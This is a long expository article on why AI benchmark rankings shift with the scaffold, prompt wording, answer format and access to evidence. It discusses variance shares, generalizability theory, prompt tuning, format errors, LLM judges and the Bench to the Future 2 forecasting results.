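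The formula predicted untried pairs better when the pair effects were smaller. When the effects had a standard deviation of 0.3, predicted abilities correlated at about 0.91 with the true ones, and predicted scores were off by about 5 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the correlation fell to about 0.58 and the error rose to 14 or 15 points. The standard deviations on the real leaderboards are 0.3 to 0.6, which is closer to 0.3 than to 1.0.

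The simulation is more informative about the core than about the full leaderboard, because even its emptiest tables contain 30% of the possible pairs, whereas the runs on SWE-bench Verified cover about 2%. The simulation also generates results from the same formula it then fits, so it can't show whether that formula suits real systems.

Hidden runs are a better test of that. Bulut left out real runs, refitted the formula and predicted their scores. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for runs whose model and scaffold both appeared in other runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the two had never appeared together:

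| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified (36 runs) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (102 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Bulut's formula | 7.4 | 4.1 |
| Average of the same model's other runs | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Average of all other runs | 19.3 | 18.4 |

Knowing the model removed most of the error on both benchmarks. Knowing the scaffold as well removed another 0.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and nothing on SWE-bench Verified, which is consistent with scaffolds explaining a small share of the differences in performance.

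The formula's 95% intervals were too narrow for repeated pairs. They contained the true ability for only 58% of the 24 runs whose exact model-scaffold pair also appeared in the other data, so two runs with the same labels can differ by much more than the formula predicts. Faulty records can also distort the pair term. Bulut excluded two runs whose files contradicted their reported scores, including one with a reported score of 69.6% whose file marked every task as failed. Including both runs would have raised the variance of the pair effects from 0.29 to 1.67.

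### How reliably a leaderboard ranks models

A reader cannot tell from variance shares whether a ranking would hold with different tasks or scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues address this with generalizability theory, a method from psychological measurement. The researcher first decides what to rank and which conditions should not affect the ranking. Reliability is the variance due to real differences between the things ranked, divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to the conditions.

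To rank models, when every model runs on the same tasks and in the same scaffolds, the formula is

reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s)).

M is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. MT measures how much the models' advantages change from task to task, MS measures how much they change from scaffold to scaffold, and E is the remaining variation in single results. The test has t tasks and s scaffolds. There is no term for a scaffold's general quality, because it raises every model's score equally and so doesn't change their order.

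To rank whole systems, MS counts as a real difference instead of noise:

reliability = (M + S + MS) / (M + S + MS + (MT + ST + E)/t).

S is the variance between scaffolds, and ST measures how much their advantages change from task to task.

In an invented example, M is 1, S is 0.6, MS is 0.8, MT and ST are both 1, and E is 3.3. With 100 tasks and one scaffold, reliability is 0.98 for systems and 0.54 for models. Increasing the number of tasks to 10,000 raises reliability for models only to 0.56, because more tasks reduce the contributions of MT and E but not that of MS. Adding a second scaffold while keeping 100 tasks raises it to 0.70.

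Hardy and colleagues reported reliabilities that follow this pattern, with 0.94 to 0.99 for systems but only 0.15 to 0.84 for models. They used 29,923 runs of nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

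They also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree on how to rank the models, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. The estimates are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

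Testing on several benchmarks improves reliability more than adding tasks to a single benchmark. With the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project that reliability would rise from about 0.44 on one benchmark to 0.75 across all nine, because an advantage a model has on only one benchmark counts for less in the average.

Hardy and colleagues, in contrast to Bulut, found no clear difference between the variance of models and the variance of scaffolds when they pooled the nine benchmarks. However, they estimated an 84% probability that which particular tasks a system solved varied more with the scaffold than with the model.

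### Running every combination

Researchers can avoid the gaps in leaderboards by running the combinations of model and scaffold themselves. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 general assistant tasks, such as web research and reading files, with three attempts at each. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Another scaffold divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model writes a plan and then carries it out.

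On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by 6 points. The interaction between model and scaffold was highly significant. Starace had predicted, before collecting data, that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models. This held for Anthropic's models on the easier tasks, where the gap between scaffolds was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7, but not on the harder tasks, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28.

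The 28-point gap excludes attempts interrupted by a software fault at the provider, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser instead of the search tool and no text editor, so the scaffold's structure may not be the only reason for the gap.

Repeated runs matter when comparing scaffolds. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that changing the scaffold shifted GPT-4o's score by 4 out of 15 customer-service tasks. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same scaffold shifted its score by 2 tasks.

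*MedicalHarness* runs each of five open models in each of five scaffolds three times, on 107 medical tasks, to separate the interaction between model and scaffold from luck. On average, the model accounts for 58% of the variation in scores, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. The shares vary by task type, and the scaffold and interaction together accounted for 40% when agents had to find facts in long patient histories.

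Much of the difference between scaffolds came from whether the agent delivered an answer at all. With one model, for example, the scaffold ZeroClaw hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations. On two of the four kinds of task, the researchers compared how often each scaffold produced an answer with how well it did on the questions that all five scaffolds answered. Answer rates differed by up to 54 percentage points, while scores on the shared questions differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons.

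The researchers then built their own scaffold and switched off one part at a time. Without the part that summarizes old messages, the Qwen model's success rate on browser tasks fell by 39 points, because the message history no longer fit in the prompt in 67 of 72 attempts. Removing the planning tool lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on the same tasks by 18 points and didn't change Qwen's.

The largest scaffold effect comes from CORE-Bench. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a corrected version with 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI, and 51.3% in another scaffold, CORE-Agent, with the same reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. So Opus leads by almost 49 points when both models use CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 leads by almost 3 when each uses its own company's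 scaffold.

The transcripts suggest a reason. Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found and repaired the fault in the original research code, but 68% of the time when they rewrote the code from scratch. They repaired the original code in 82% of cases in Codex CLI and 49% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 had the same score, 82.1%, in CORE-Agent and a third scaffold, OpenCode, but its outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and scaffold can't be cleanly separated here.

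### Why the shares differ between studies

Studies disagree about whether the model or the scaffold affects scores more. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffold. In a three-by-three test on SWE-bench Verified by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models. On the scientific tasks of *DeltaScience* (2026), changing the scaffold of one model raised its score by 11.0 points, while swapping models within a scaffold changed scores by 5.1 to 6.0 points.

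These results are consistent, because the share of variance explained by models or scaffolds depends on which ones the researchers included. If all the models are about equally strong, most of the variation has to come from somewhere else. Zhang, Xu and colleagues limit their claim about the importance of scaffolds to long tasks and models of comparable strength.

The effect can be very large. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Bench*, ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and programming tasks. They did not calculate variance shares, but their 70 average scores are enough to do so. Eight of the ten models are close together, averaging between 66 and 71 points out of 100 across the scaffolds. Gemma-4-31B averages 57. Qwen3.8-27B averages 53, because it scores between 58 and 65 in five scaffolds but only 26 and 34 in the other two, Goose and Nanobot. The shares for different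 selections are:

| Models and scaffolds included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight similar models, all seven scaffolds | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Eight similar models, without Nanobot | 44% | 5% | 51% |
| Eight similar models and Gemma, all seven scaffolds | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| All ten models, all seven scaffolds | 51% | 11% | 38% |

Adding one weak model raises the models' share from 31% to 71%, even though the scaffolds are unchanged. Removing Nanobot, the scaffold on which most of the eight models score lowest, cuts the scaffolds' share from 28% to 5%. Qwen's failures in two scaffolds more than double the share for interaction and luck.

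The same thing happened in Bulut's analysis. In the core of SWE-bench Verified, the variance of the scaffolds was 0.85, not far below the 1.19 across all runs, but the variance of the models was 5.11, up from 1.66. Much of the rise in the models' share from 53% to 81% therefore comes from the models in the core differing more from one another. Researchers who report shares should also report the variances so that readers can see such changes.

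A variance share also doesn't directly explain the gap between two particular models. If the choice of model accounts for 81% of the variation on a leaderboard, it may account for a different share of model A's lead over model B. The scaffold's general quality explains none of the lead if both models ran in the same scaffold, but the scaffolds may explain all of it if equally strong models ran in different ones.

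Large interactions don't always help in choosing a scaffold either. Yao and colleagues used some of their tasks to pick the best scaffold for each model, then compared these choices with a single scaffold for all models on the remaining tasks. Average scores changed by no more than 0.14 points, although the share of tasks completed perfectly rose by about 2.5 to 2.7 points.

### Runs that teams submit themselves

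Even an analysis with plenty of overlap can't establish causes if teams choose which combinations to submit. A skilled team may pick the strongest model, build a scaffold around it and spend months tuning the two together. Another team may spend only an afternoon trying the same scaffold with an older model. Any gains from the first team's extra work would then be counted as effects of the model, the scaffold or the pair. Newer models also tend to run in newer versions of a scaffold, and labels often omit the version. For these reasons, Bulut and Liu et al. both say that their estimates are not causal.

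The problem affects Terminal-Bench 2.0 too, although its organizers grade every submission with the same software. They ran many models in Terminus 2 themselves, so those comparisons are less affected by differences in effort. Bulut recommends that leaderboards run every new model in a reference scaffold like Terminus 2 and a few strong models in every new scaffold.

The choice of reference scaffold also affects the comparison. If CORE-Bench had used only CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 would have looked about half as capable as Opus 4.6. Running both models in a second scaffold would have shown that much of this gap depends on CORE-Agent.

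## Prompt sensitivity

Rewording a scaffold's prompt can change which of two models scores higher, even if nothing else about the test changes. Benchmarks usually give all models the same prompt, which may suit one model better than another. If it does, part of the gap in their scores comes from the choice of prompt.

### Three ways to compare two models

Let s(A, p) be model A's score with prompt p. A researcher who has several prompts can compare A with B in three ways:

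| Comparison | Gap | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| One shared prompt | s(A, p) − s(B, p) | A does better than B with this prompt |
| Each model's best prompt | max s(A, p) − max s(B, p) | A does better for developers who tune the prompt to the model they choose |
| Average over many prompts | mean s(A, p) − mean s(B, p) | A does better for people who write prompts like these and don't tune them |

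If a company wants to replace the model in a product and keep its existing prompts, it needs the shared-prompt comparison, run on those prompts. If it plans to rewrite them, it needs the best-prompt comparison.

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models with five kinds of prompt on seven benchmarks, three general and four medical. One prompt was the standard question-only format of HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford. Another put the same instruction into a structured template, and a third also asked the model to reason step by step. The other two came from optimisers, programs that try many prompts and keep the one that scores best. Each model's best prompt beat HELM's by about 6 percentage points on average, and the ranking of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks.

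The table gives all three gaps, computed from their scores, for OpenAI's o3 Mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three benchmarks, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on one. MedCalc-Bench consists of medical calculations based on patient notes, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | HELM's prompt | Each model's best prompt | Average over the five prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
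| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini leads by 13.0 | Claude leads by 0.6 | o3 Mini leads by 5.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini leads by 0.8 | Claude leads by 2.2 | Claude leads by 2.0 |
| GPQA | o3 Mini leads by 0.6 | o3 Mini leads by 4.3 | o3 Mini leads by 3.6 |
| GSM8K | Gemini leads by 2.9 | GPT-4o leads by 6.5 | GPT-4o leads by 4.9 |

Each score has a margin of error of 2 to 5 points, so the leads of less than 1 point are effectively ties.

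### The prompt's share of a gap

The prompt's share of a performance gap is the observed gap minus the gap that remains when each model has its best prompt. On MedCalc-Bench, the share is 13.0 − (−0.6) = 13.6 points, slightly more than the whole gap. This equals the difference between the models' gains from their best prompts, which were 14.3 points for Claude and 0.7 for o3 Mini. On GPQA, the share is −3.7 points because o3 Mini gained more from a better prompt than Claude did.

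Using the average over the five prompts instead of the best prompt lowers the prompt's share on MedCalc-Bench to 8.0 points. That figure depends on which prompts are included. Two of the five don't ask for reasoning, and Claude scored about 21% with each, compared with 34% to 35% with the other three.

Most of the improvement Aali and colleagues found came from asking models to reason. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the structured template, 66.2% when the prompt also asked for reasoning, and 66.3% with the optimisers. Of the six models, only o3 Mini reasons at length even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. So on MedCalc-Bench, the prompt's share mostly reflects whether Claude reasoned before answering.

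*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats a prompt's wording as a random factor, as generalizability theory treats the scaffold. This is valid only if the prompts have the same task, answer format and amount of reasoning. If the gap between two models varies across prompts with standard deviation σ, the average gap over k prompts has a standard error of σ/√k.

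On MMLU-Pro, Claude's lead over o3 Mini with the five prompts was −0.8, −0.7, 3.5, 3.6 and 4.5 points. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 2.6, so the standard error is 1.1 and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 5. Even if the five prompts were a random sample of reasonable prompts, they would be too few to show which model is better on average. With 100 prompts, the standard error would be about 0.3. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses 100 variants, and its ranking of the models is stable.

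As with scaffolds, how much the prompt matters depends on how far apart the models are. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares 15 models using several prompts that range from generic to specific. A typical model's score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. But many models in the middle score so closely that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 can move one by several places. On this benchmark, the prompt could therefore explain the whole gap between two neighbouring models, though not the gap between the best and the worst.

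### Small changes to the wording

Prompts can also differ in ways that seem unimportant. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They added typos or extra spaces, put quotation marks or blank lines around the question, gave the model a persona, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the text. A language model and human experts checked samples and found that 99.8% of them kept all the information needed to answer.

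They then ranked six open models from the Llama and Qwen families before and after each change. A single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, counting even swaps between models that were almost tied. Rank correlation measures how much the ranking changed, and with six models, a swap between two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.94. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, equivalent to one or two such swaps. Quotation marks and blank lines gave 0.63 to 0.67, about the same as moving one model three places.

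Rewording or padding a prompt can change the ranking because it lowers the models' scores by different amounts. On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful kind of padding around the question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 21.6 points on average and Qwen3 32B's by 5.4. A test that used that padding would widen Qwen's lead by about 16 points. Paraphrases lowered the open models' scores by only about 1 point or less. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by paraphrasing them in standard language.

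They also divide the variation in a model's results into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt.

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, V_item is the variance between questions, and V_prompt is the variance between versions of the same question. If a model answers two questions in four versions each, and gets the first right every time and the second right twice, its accuracy is 6/8 and the total variance of Y is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The variance between versions is 0 for the first question and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the second, so V_prompt is their average, 0.125, or two-thirds of the total.

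V_prompt was about half of the total variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper limits, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version of the prompt only once and so couldn't separate the effect of wording from random variation. A large share can also reflect a small effect, because a model that answers 99% of questions correctly has very little total variance.

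### Tuning the prompt for each model

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimization before Evaluation* that anyone choosing a model for an application should tune the prompt for each candidate before comparing them. They tested five unnamed models on three public benchmarks and five datasets from business software. GPT-4o suggested better instructions after seeing a model's results on a few training examples, and the optimiser kept a new instruction only if it scored higher on separate validation examples.

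Kendall's tau compares the rankings before and after tuning. It is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. It averaged 0.23 over the eight datasets, meaning that roughly 38% of pairs swapped. When the optimiser also chose worked examples for the prompt, on the public benchmarks only, the average was 0.36. Tuning hardly changed the ranking for sorting users' requests into three categories (tau of 0.95), but mostly reversed it for answering questions as a consultant on company products (−0.40).

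Tuning also changed which model scored highest. On GSM8K, the school math benchmark, Model B led with the original prompt, but Model D, the smallest of the five at 8 billion parameters, led with tuned instructions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, tuning moved the lead from Model C to Model B.

Some of these swaps may be due to chance, because Sadjoli and colleagues tuned each prompt only once, and a single tuning run can go badly wrong. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, repeated one kind of prompt search with different random starting points. On a financial analysis task, the untuned prompt scored 0.67 out of 1, but three of the five searches produced prompts that scored only 0.13 to 0.14. A researcher who ran the search once for each model could easily mistake such a failure for a weakness of the model.

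Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, show how far a leaderboard can move if someone chooses the prompts selectively. They studied six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. They wrote about 40 short prompts for each of 11 datasets with the help of language models, then recalculated the leaderboard with different choices of prompt:

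- When one model used its best prompts and the others kept their default ones, bge-large rose from fifth place to third.
- When one model used its best prompts and the others used their worst, any of the six could come first, including bge-small, which was last with the default prompts.

The first case is realistic, because the leaderboard Kostiuk and Enevoldsen studied lets developers supply a prompt for their own model. Most models' published scores were above the median of their scores over the 40 prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that this needn't be deliberate, since a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development. The second case is an upper limit on what choosing prompts can do. No public leaderboard works that way, since developers control only their own prompts. All six models are small, with at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less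 sensitive.

### Wrong answers and wrong formats

Prompts usually specify an answer format, and a model that answers correctly in a different format can get no credit. *Script Fragmentation and Format* (Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in ten open models on eight benchmarks, in English and in Bengali translation. The prompt asked for "Correct Answer: [option]", and each response was scored in two ways. Exact matching accepted a response only if it began with the correct option, after minor adjustments such as ignoring capitalization. A GPT-based judge accepted a response if it meant the same as the correct answer.

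They also counted the responses that didn't begin with any valid option, whether right or wrong, and called their share the response error rate (RER). On any set of questions,

exact-match score = (1 − RER) × accuracy on the responses in a valid format.

The last factor roughly estimates what a model knows without relying on the judge. The table applies the formula to averages over all the benchmarks, so the figures in that column are approximate. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

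| Model and language | Exact match | RER | Accuracy on valid responses | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, English | 0.895 | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.856 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, Bengali | 0.599 | 0.247 | 0.80 | 0.767 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, English | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.91 | 0.935 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, Bengali | 0.638 | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0.879 |
| Mistral 7B, English | 0.170 | 0.733 | 0.64 | 0.627 |

DeepSeek-R1 70B reasons before it answers, so almost half of its English responses began with something other than an option. In English, it ranked ninth of the ten models under exact matching and first under the judge. It trailed Qwen 2.5 72B by 0.437 under exact matching, but the two were about equally accurate among responses in a valid format, so nearly all of Qwen's lead came from response format.

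Format errors can also distort the gap between a model's scores in two languages. Qwen 2.5 72B scored 0.295 lower in Bengali than in English under exact matching, but only 0.089 lower according to the judge, because it broke the format in a quarter of its Bengali responses and almost never in English. DeepSeek-R1 70B scored 0.179 higher in Bengali than in English under exact matching, but slightly lower according to the judge.

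The judge makes mistakes too. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best continuation of a short passage, the judge gave seven models 0.35 to 0.42 in English. Exact matching gave them 0.58 to 0.91, and most of them made hardly any format errors. The two DeepSeek models scored about 0.9 with the judge, probably because they restate the whole continuation instead of giving only its label. HellaSwag alone adds 0.05 to 0.06 to DeepSeek's average lead over models with these low scores, which is most of its 0.079 lead over Qwen. DeepSeek's first place is therefore less certain than the finding that exact matching badly underrates it. Without HellaSwag, Qwen's gap between the languages is 0.247 under exact matching and 0.116 under the judge, so the conclusion about format holds.

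A language model used as a judge also has a prompt, and its wording can change the verdicts. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models the same judging tasks in five wordings that human reviewers considered equivalent. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.89 when the judges ran five times with the same wording. When the wording changed, agreement fell to an average of 0.47 for judging whether answers were correct and 0.28 for rating open-ended responses. In some settings, changing the wording reversed the order of the models being evaluated. Combining verdicts from several wordings made the results much more stable.

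### Objections to tuned prompts

The best-prompt comparison is biased because the highest score usually reflects chance as well as the prompt's quality. Suppose 40 prompts are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will be about 4.3 points too high on average. With only 5 prompts, it will be about 2.3 points too high. If A's developers try 40 prompts and B's try 5, A will appear to lead by about 2 points on average even when the two models are equal.

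The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure the score on another. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 tuned prompts raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on the tasks used for tuning and 5.2 points on new ones, so about a third of the gain did not carry over. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), tuning with a validation set of 24 tasks raised a research agent's score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about other topics, a smaller gain than on the validation set. Aali and colleagues' optimisers never used the test questions either, but picking the best of the five prompts by test score still inflates the result slightly.

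Testing a tuned prompt on separate tasks doesn't reveal every problem. According to *TextReg* (2026), a tuned prompt can work on new tasks of the same kind but fail on harder or slightly different ones, often because it has accumulated narrow instructions that fit the tuning examples. An optimiser can also fit the prompt to the scorer. When Yang and Li tuned a prompt for GPT-6 on their financial analysis task, the score rose by about 0.14. The new prompt contained rules derived from the scorer's feedback, such as the summary layout that the scorer rewarded. Yang and Li attribute about 0.035 of the gain to these rules and the rest to better instructions. These estimates are rough, since their tests typically used 20 examples. New tasks with the same scorer would not expose this problem, because the rules would raise scores there too.

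Equal tuning effort is hard to define. Sadjoli and colleagues used the same tuning procedure for every model, but that procedure may not help all models equally. GPT-4o suggested all the instructions, which may suit some models better than others. In one case, the search for worked examples found no new prompt. Giving each model its own specialist would be more realistic for large companies, but then the performance gap would partly reflect the specialists' skill.

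A more basic objection is that a model that needs a special prompt may really be worse. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched o3 Mini only when the prompt asked it to reason. A developer can add that request once, so for them the two models are about equally good. Someone who types a question into a chat window may not think to ask, and would get better answers from o3 Mini. The 13-point gap is therefore a real difference in how the two models perform without that request, but poor evidence of a difference in medical knowledge or arithmetic.

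### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Early chat models could be extremely sensitive to the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored as low as 9%. It also cites a 2024 study of 20 models and 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking.

On questions with a definite answer, the wording of the instructions now matters much less to strong models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and follow set steps, and a third asked for a single letter. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6% respectively, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Statistical tests showed the prompts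 to be equivalent to within 2 points for both models. However, these questions are easy for them, and a model can answer easy questions correctly even with a poor prompt. For two small models that scored about 60%, the differences were also below 2 points, but the results were too uncertain to establish equivalence.

Yang and Li found similar results on harder questions. Four kinds of optimiser produced no significant gain for a newer reasoning model, Qwen3.8-flash, which scored between 85% and 87% on 190 GPQA questions with all five methods they compared. They conclude that tuning a prompt can fix format errors but can't supply facts a model lacks. However, GPT-6 gained 0.14 on the financial task with the same optimiser that produced no gain for Qwen, so tuning can still change the gap between two recent models.

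Typos still lower the accuracy of AI models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced one letter with a neighbouring key in 10% of the words in questions from four reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5.4 fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with reasoning switched off, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it on. The older GPT-4o fell from 87.8% to 79.8%. GPT-5.4 with reasoning led GPT-4o by 2.7 points on clean text but trailed it by 4.0 on text with typos. They used only 100 questions from each benchmark for these models, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain, but the results don't suggest that newer models handle typos better. Adding filler words such as "um" did almost no harm to the four open models they tested.

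Open-ended tasks are also sensitive to wording. *AlienBench* (2026) scores how novel a model's invented creatures are. GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 across six wordings of the prompt. Part of that range reflects luck or a different request, because each new wording had only ten responses and some differed in content, for example by stating that the creature had evolved on its planet.

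*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of current models. It covers 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 16 of them released after the questions were written. It has 136 groups of four closely related prompts, all simple for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. But the chance that a model would answer all four prompts in a group correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in a row, averaged 85.8%.

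If failures fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61% of the time. The higher figure means the failures cluster in particular groups of prompts. Wording may be part of the reason, but the four prompts in a group can also differ in their pictures, details and correct answers, so some may be harder. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, which makes the current models look less reliable than they would on ordinary simple questions.

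## Access to information

A model with a search tool selects its own evidence by choosing what to look up, which pages to read and when to stop. If it outperforms another model, it may have found better evidence or evaluated similar evidence better.

Researchers can separate the effects of information and judgment by measuring the gap between models twice, once when each model does its own research and once when all of them receive the same evidence and can't search. Any gap that remains in the second test should reflect judgment. Forecasting suits this design because models can't look up answers that nobody has published yet.

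Forecasting tests are slow if testers have to wait for the events to happen. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) avoids this delay with "pastcasting", in which a model forecasts past events. The model can search only a saved copy of the web from before the outcome.

### Bench to the Future 2

The successor, Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), appeared in April 2026. It has 1,417 yes-or-no questions from October 2025, such as whether Brazil's lower house would pass a bill on recycling and reuse by the end of the year. Each question comes with an average of about 10,100 saved web pages. Liptay and colleagues ran four models as agents that could search and read these pages for up to ten rounds. An agent typically read 5 to 20 pages in full. In a second test, the same models received ready-made research summaries and couldn't search.

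The table gives the results of both tests. For the Brier score and calibration lower is better, and for refinement higher is better.

| Model | Brier, own research | Calibration | Refinement | Brier, shared summaries | Calibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
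| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.156 | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.163 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

With its own research, Opus scores 0.131 and leads Gemini, at 0.143, by 0.012. With the shared summaries, Opus scores 0.153 and trails Gemini, at 0.141, by 0.012. The gap therefore changes by 0.024, which would attribute twice the original lead to information access. Almost all of the change comes from Opus, which got worse by 0.022, while Gemini improved by 0.002. For scale, a forecaster who is 15 percentage points away from the ideal probability on every question loses about 0.02.

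The 95% interval for Opus's lead with its own research is 0.002 to 0.021. If the second gap is about as uncertain and the errors are independent, the interval for the change in the gap is roughly 0.01 to 0.04. A second run of the Opus agent scored the same as the first, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

In *Opus 4.6 does better research, Gemini 3.1 has better judgment*, FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, considers it reasonable to extend the title's finding beyond forecasting. That conclusion assumes that the summaries favor neither model, that nothing else about the second test affected the two models differently, and that a model judges supplied evidence as well as evidence it found itself.

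### What calibration and refinement add

A forecaster who loses access to good evidence should lose refinement but can stay well calibrated, like a meteorologist who always forecasts London's average chance of rain.

Opus lost 0.012 in refinement and Gemini gained 0.002, which accounts for 0.014 of the 0.024 change. The other 0.010 comes from calibration, which got worse for Opus and stayed the same for Gemini. So a little over half of the change looks like a loss of evidence, and the rest may have another cause.

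GPT-5.4 and Grok also became less well calibrated, by 0.016 and 0.017, for reasons that Liptay and colleagues could not identify. Both models' refinement rose, by 0.011 and 0.017, which nearly cancelled out the worse calibration, so their Brier scores barely moved. The summaries apparently contained better evidence than these models had found themselves, but something about the second test worsened the calibration of three of the four models.

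Refinement is also an imperfect measure of evidence. Bosse and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro forecast 500 questions from research that GPT-5 had gathered. They then had GPT-5 research and forecast three to five smaller questions related to each one, and gave Gemini the additional material. Its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. All of the gain came from calibration, which improved from 0.026 to 0.008, while refinement fell from 0.091 to 0.083. Both estimates are noisy with 500 questions, but extra research can evidently help in ways that refinement doesn't capture.

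### Other explanations for the reversal

A third model, a GPT-5 agent, gathered the shared summaries on the live web between 21 and 27 October 2025. The test therefore replaced both Opus's and Gemini's research with GPT-5's, and never directly compared Opus's research with Gemini's. Summaries also leave things out, and a model can't go back to the page to check a doubtful detail.

Poor evidence can be worse than none. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tests one model, Claude Opus 4.8, with one prompt and varies only the evidence. The model was right on 81.0% of 63 factual claims with no evidence, 38.1% with passages from a simple keyword search, and 87.3% with the correct evidence. A shared-evidence test therefore benefits from a third condition with no evidence, to measure how much the shared material helps or harms each model.

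The prompts differed too. The agents' prompt was to research the question and "produce the most accurate probabilistic forecast you can", while the prompt for the summaries was only to give a probability based on the information provided, with a brief rationale. When Liptay and colleagues gave Gemini the same summaries with a prompt containing forecasting advice, its Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.129, a gain as large as the gap in either test.

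Opus as an agent scored 0.131 both with and without the same advice. For the summaries with advice, Liptay and colleagues report only the best model's score, which leaves out Opus. Gemini's lead on shared evidence would stay the same if the advice also helped Opus by 0.012, and would disappear if it helped Opus by 0.024. Gemini with summaries and advice scored 0.129, practically level with Opus doing its own research, so a developer who can supply good research has little reason to prefer Opus.

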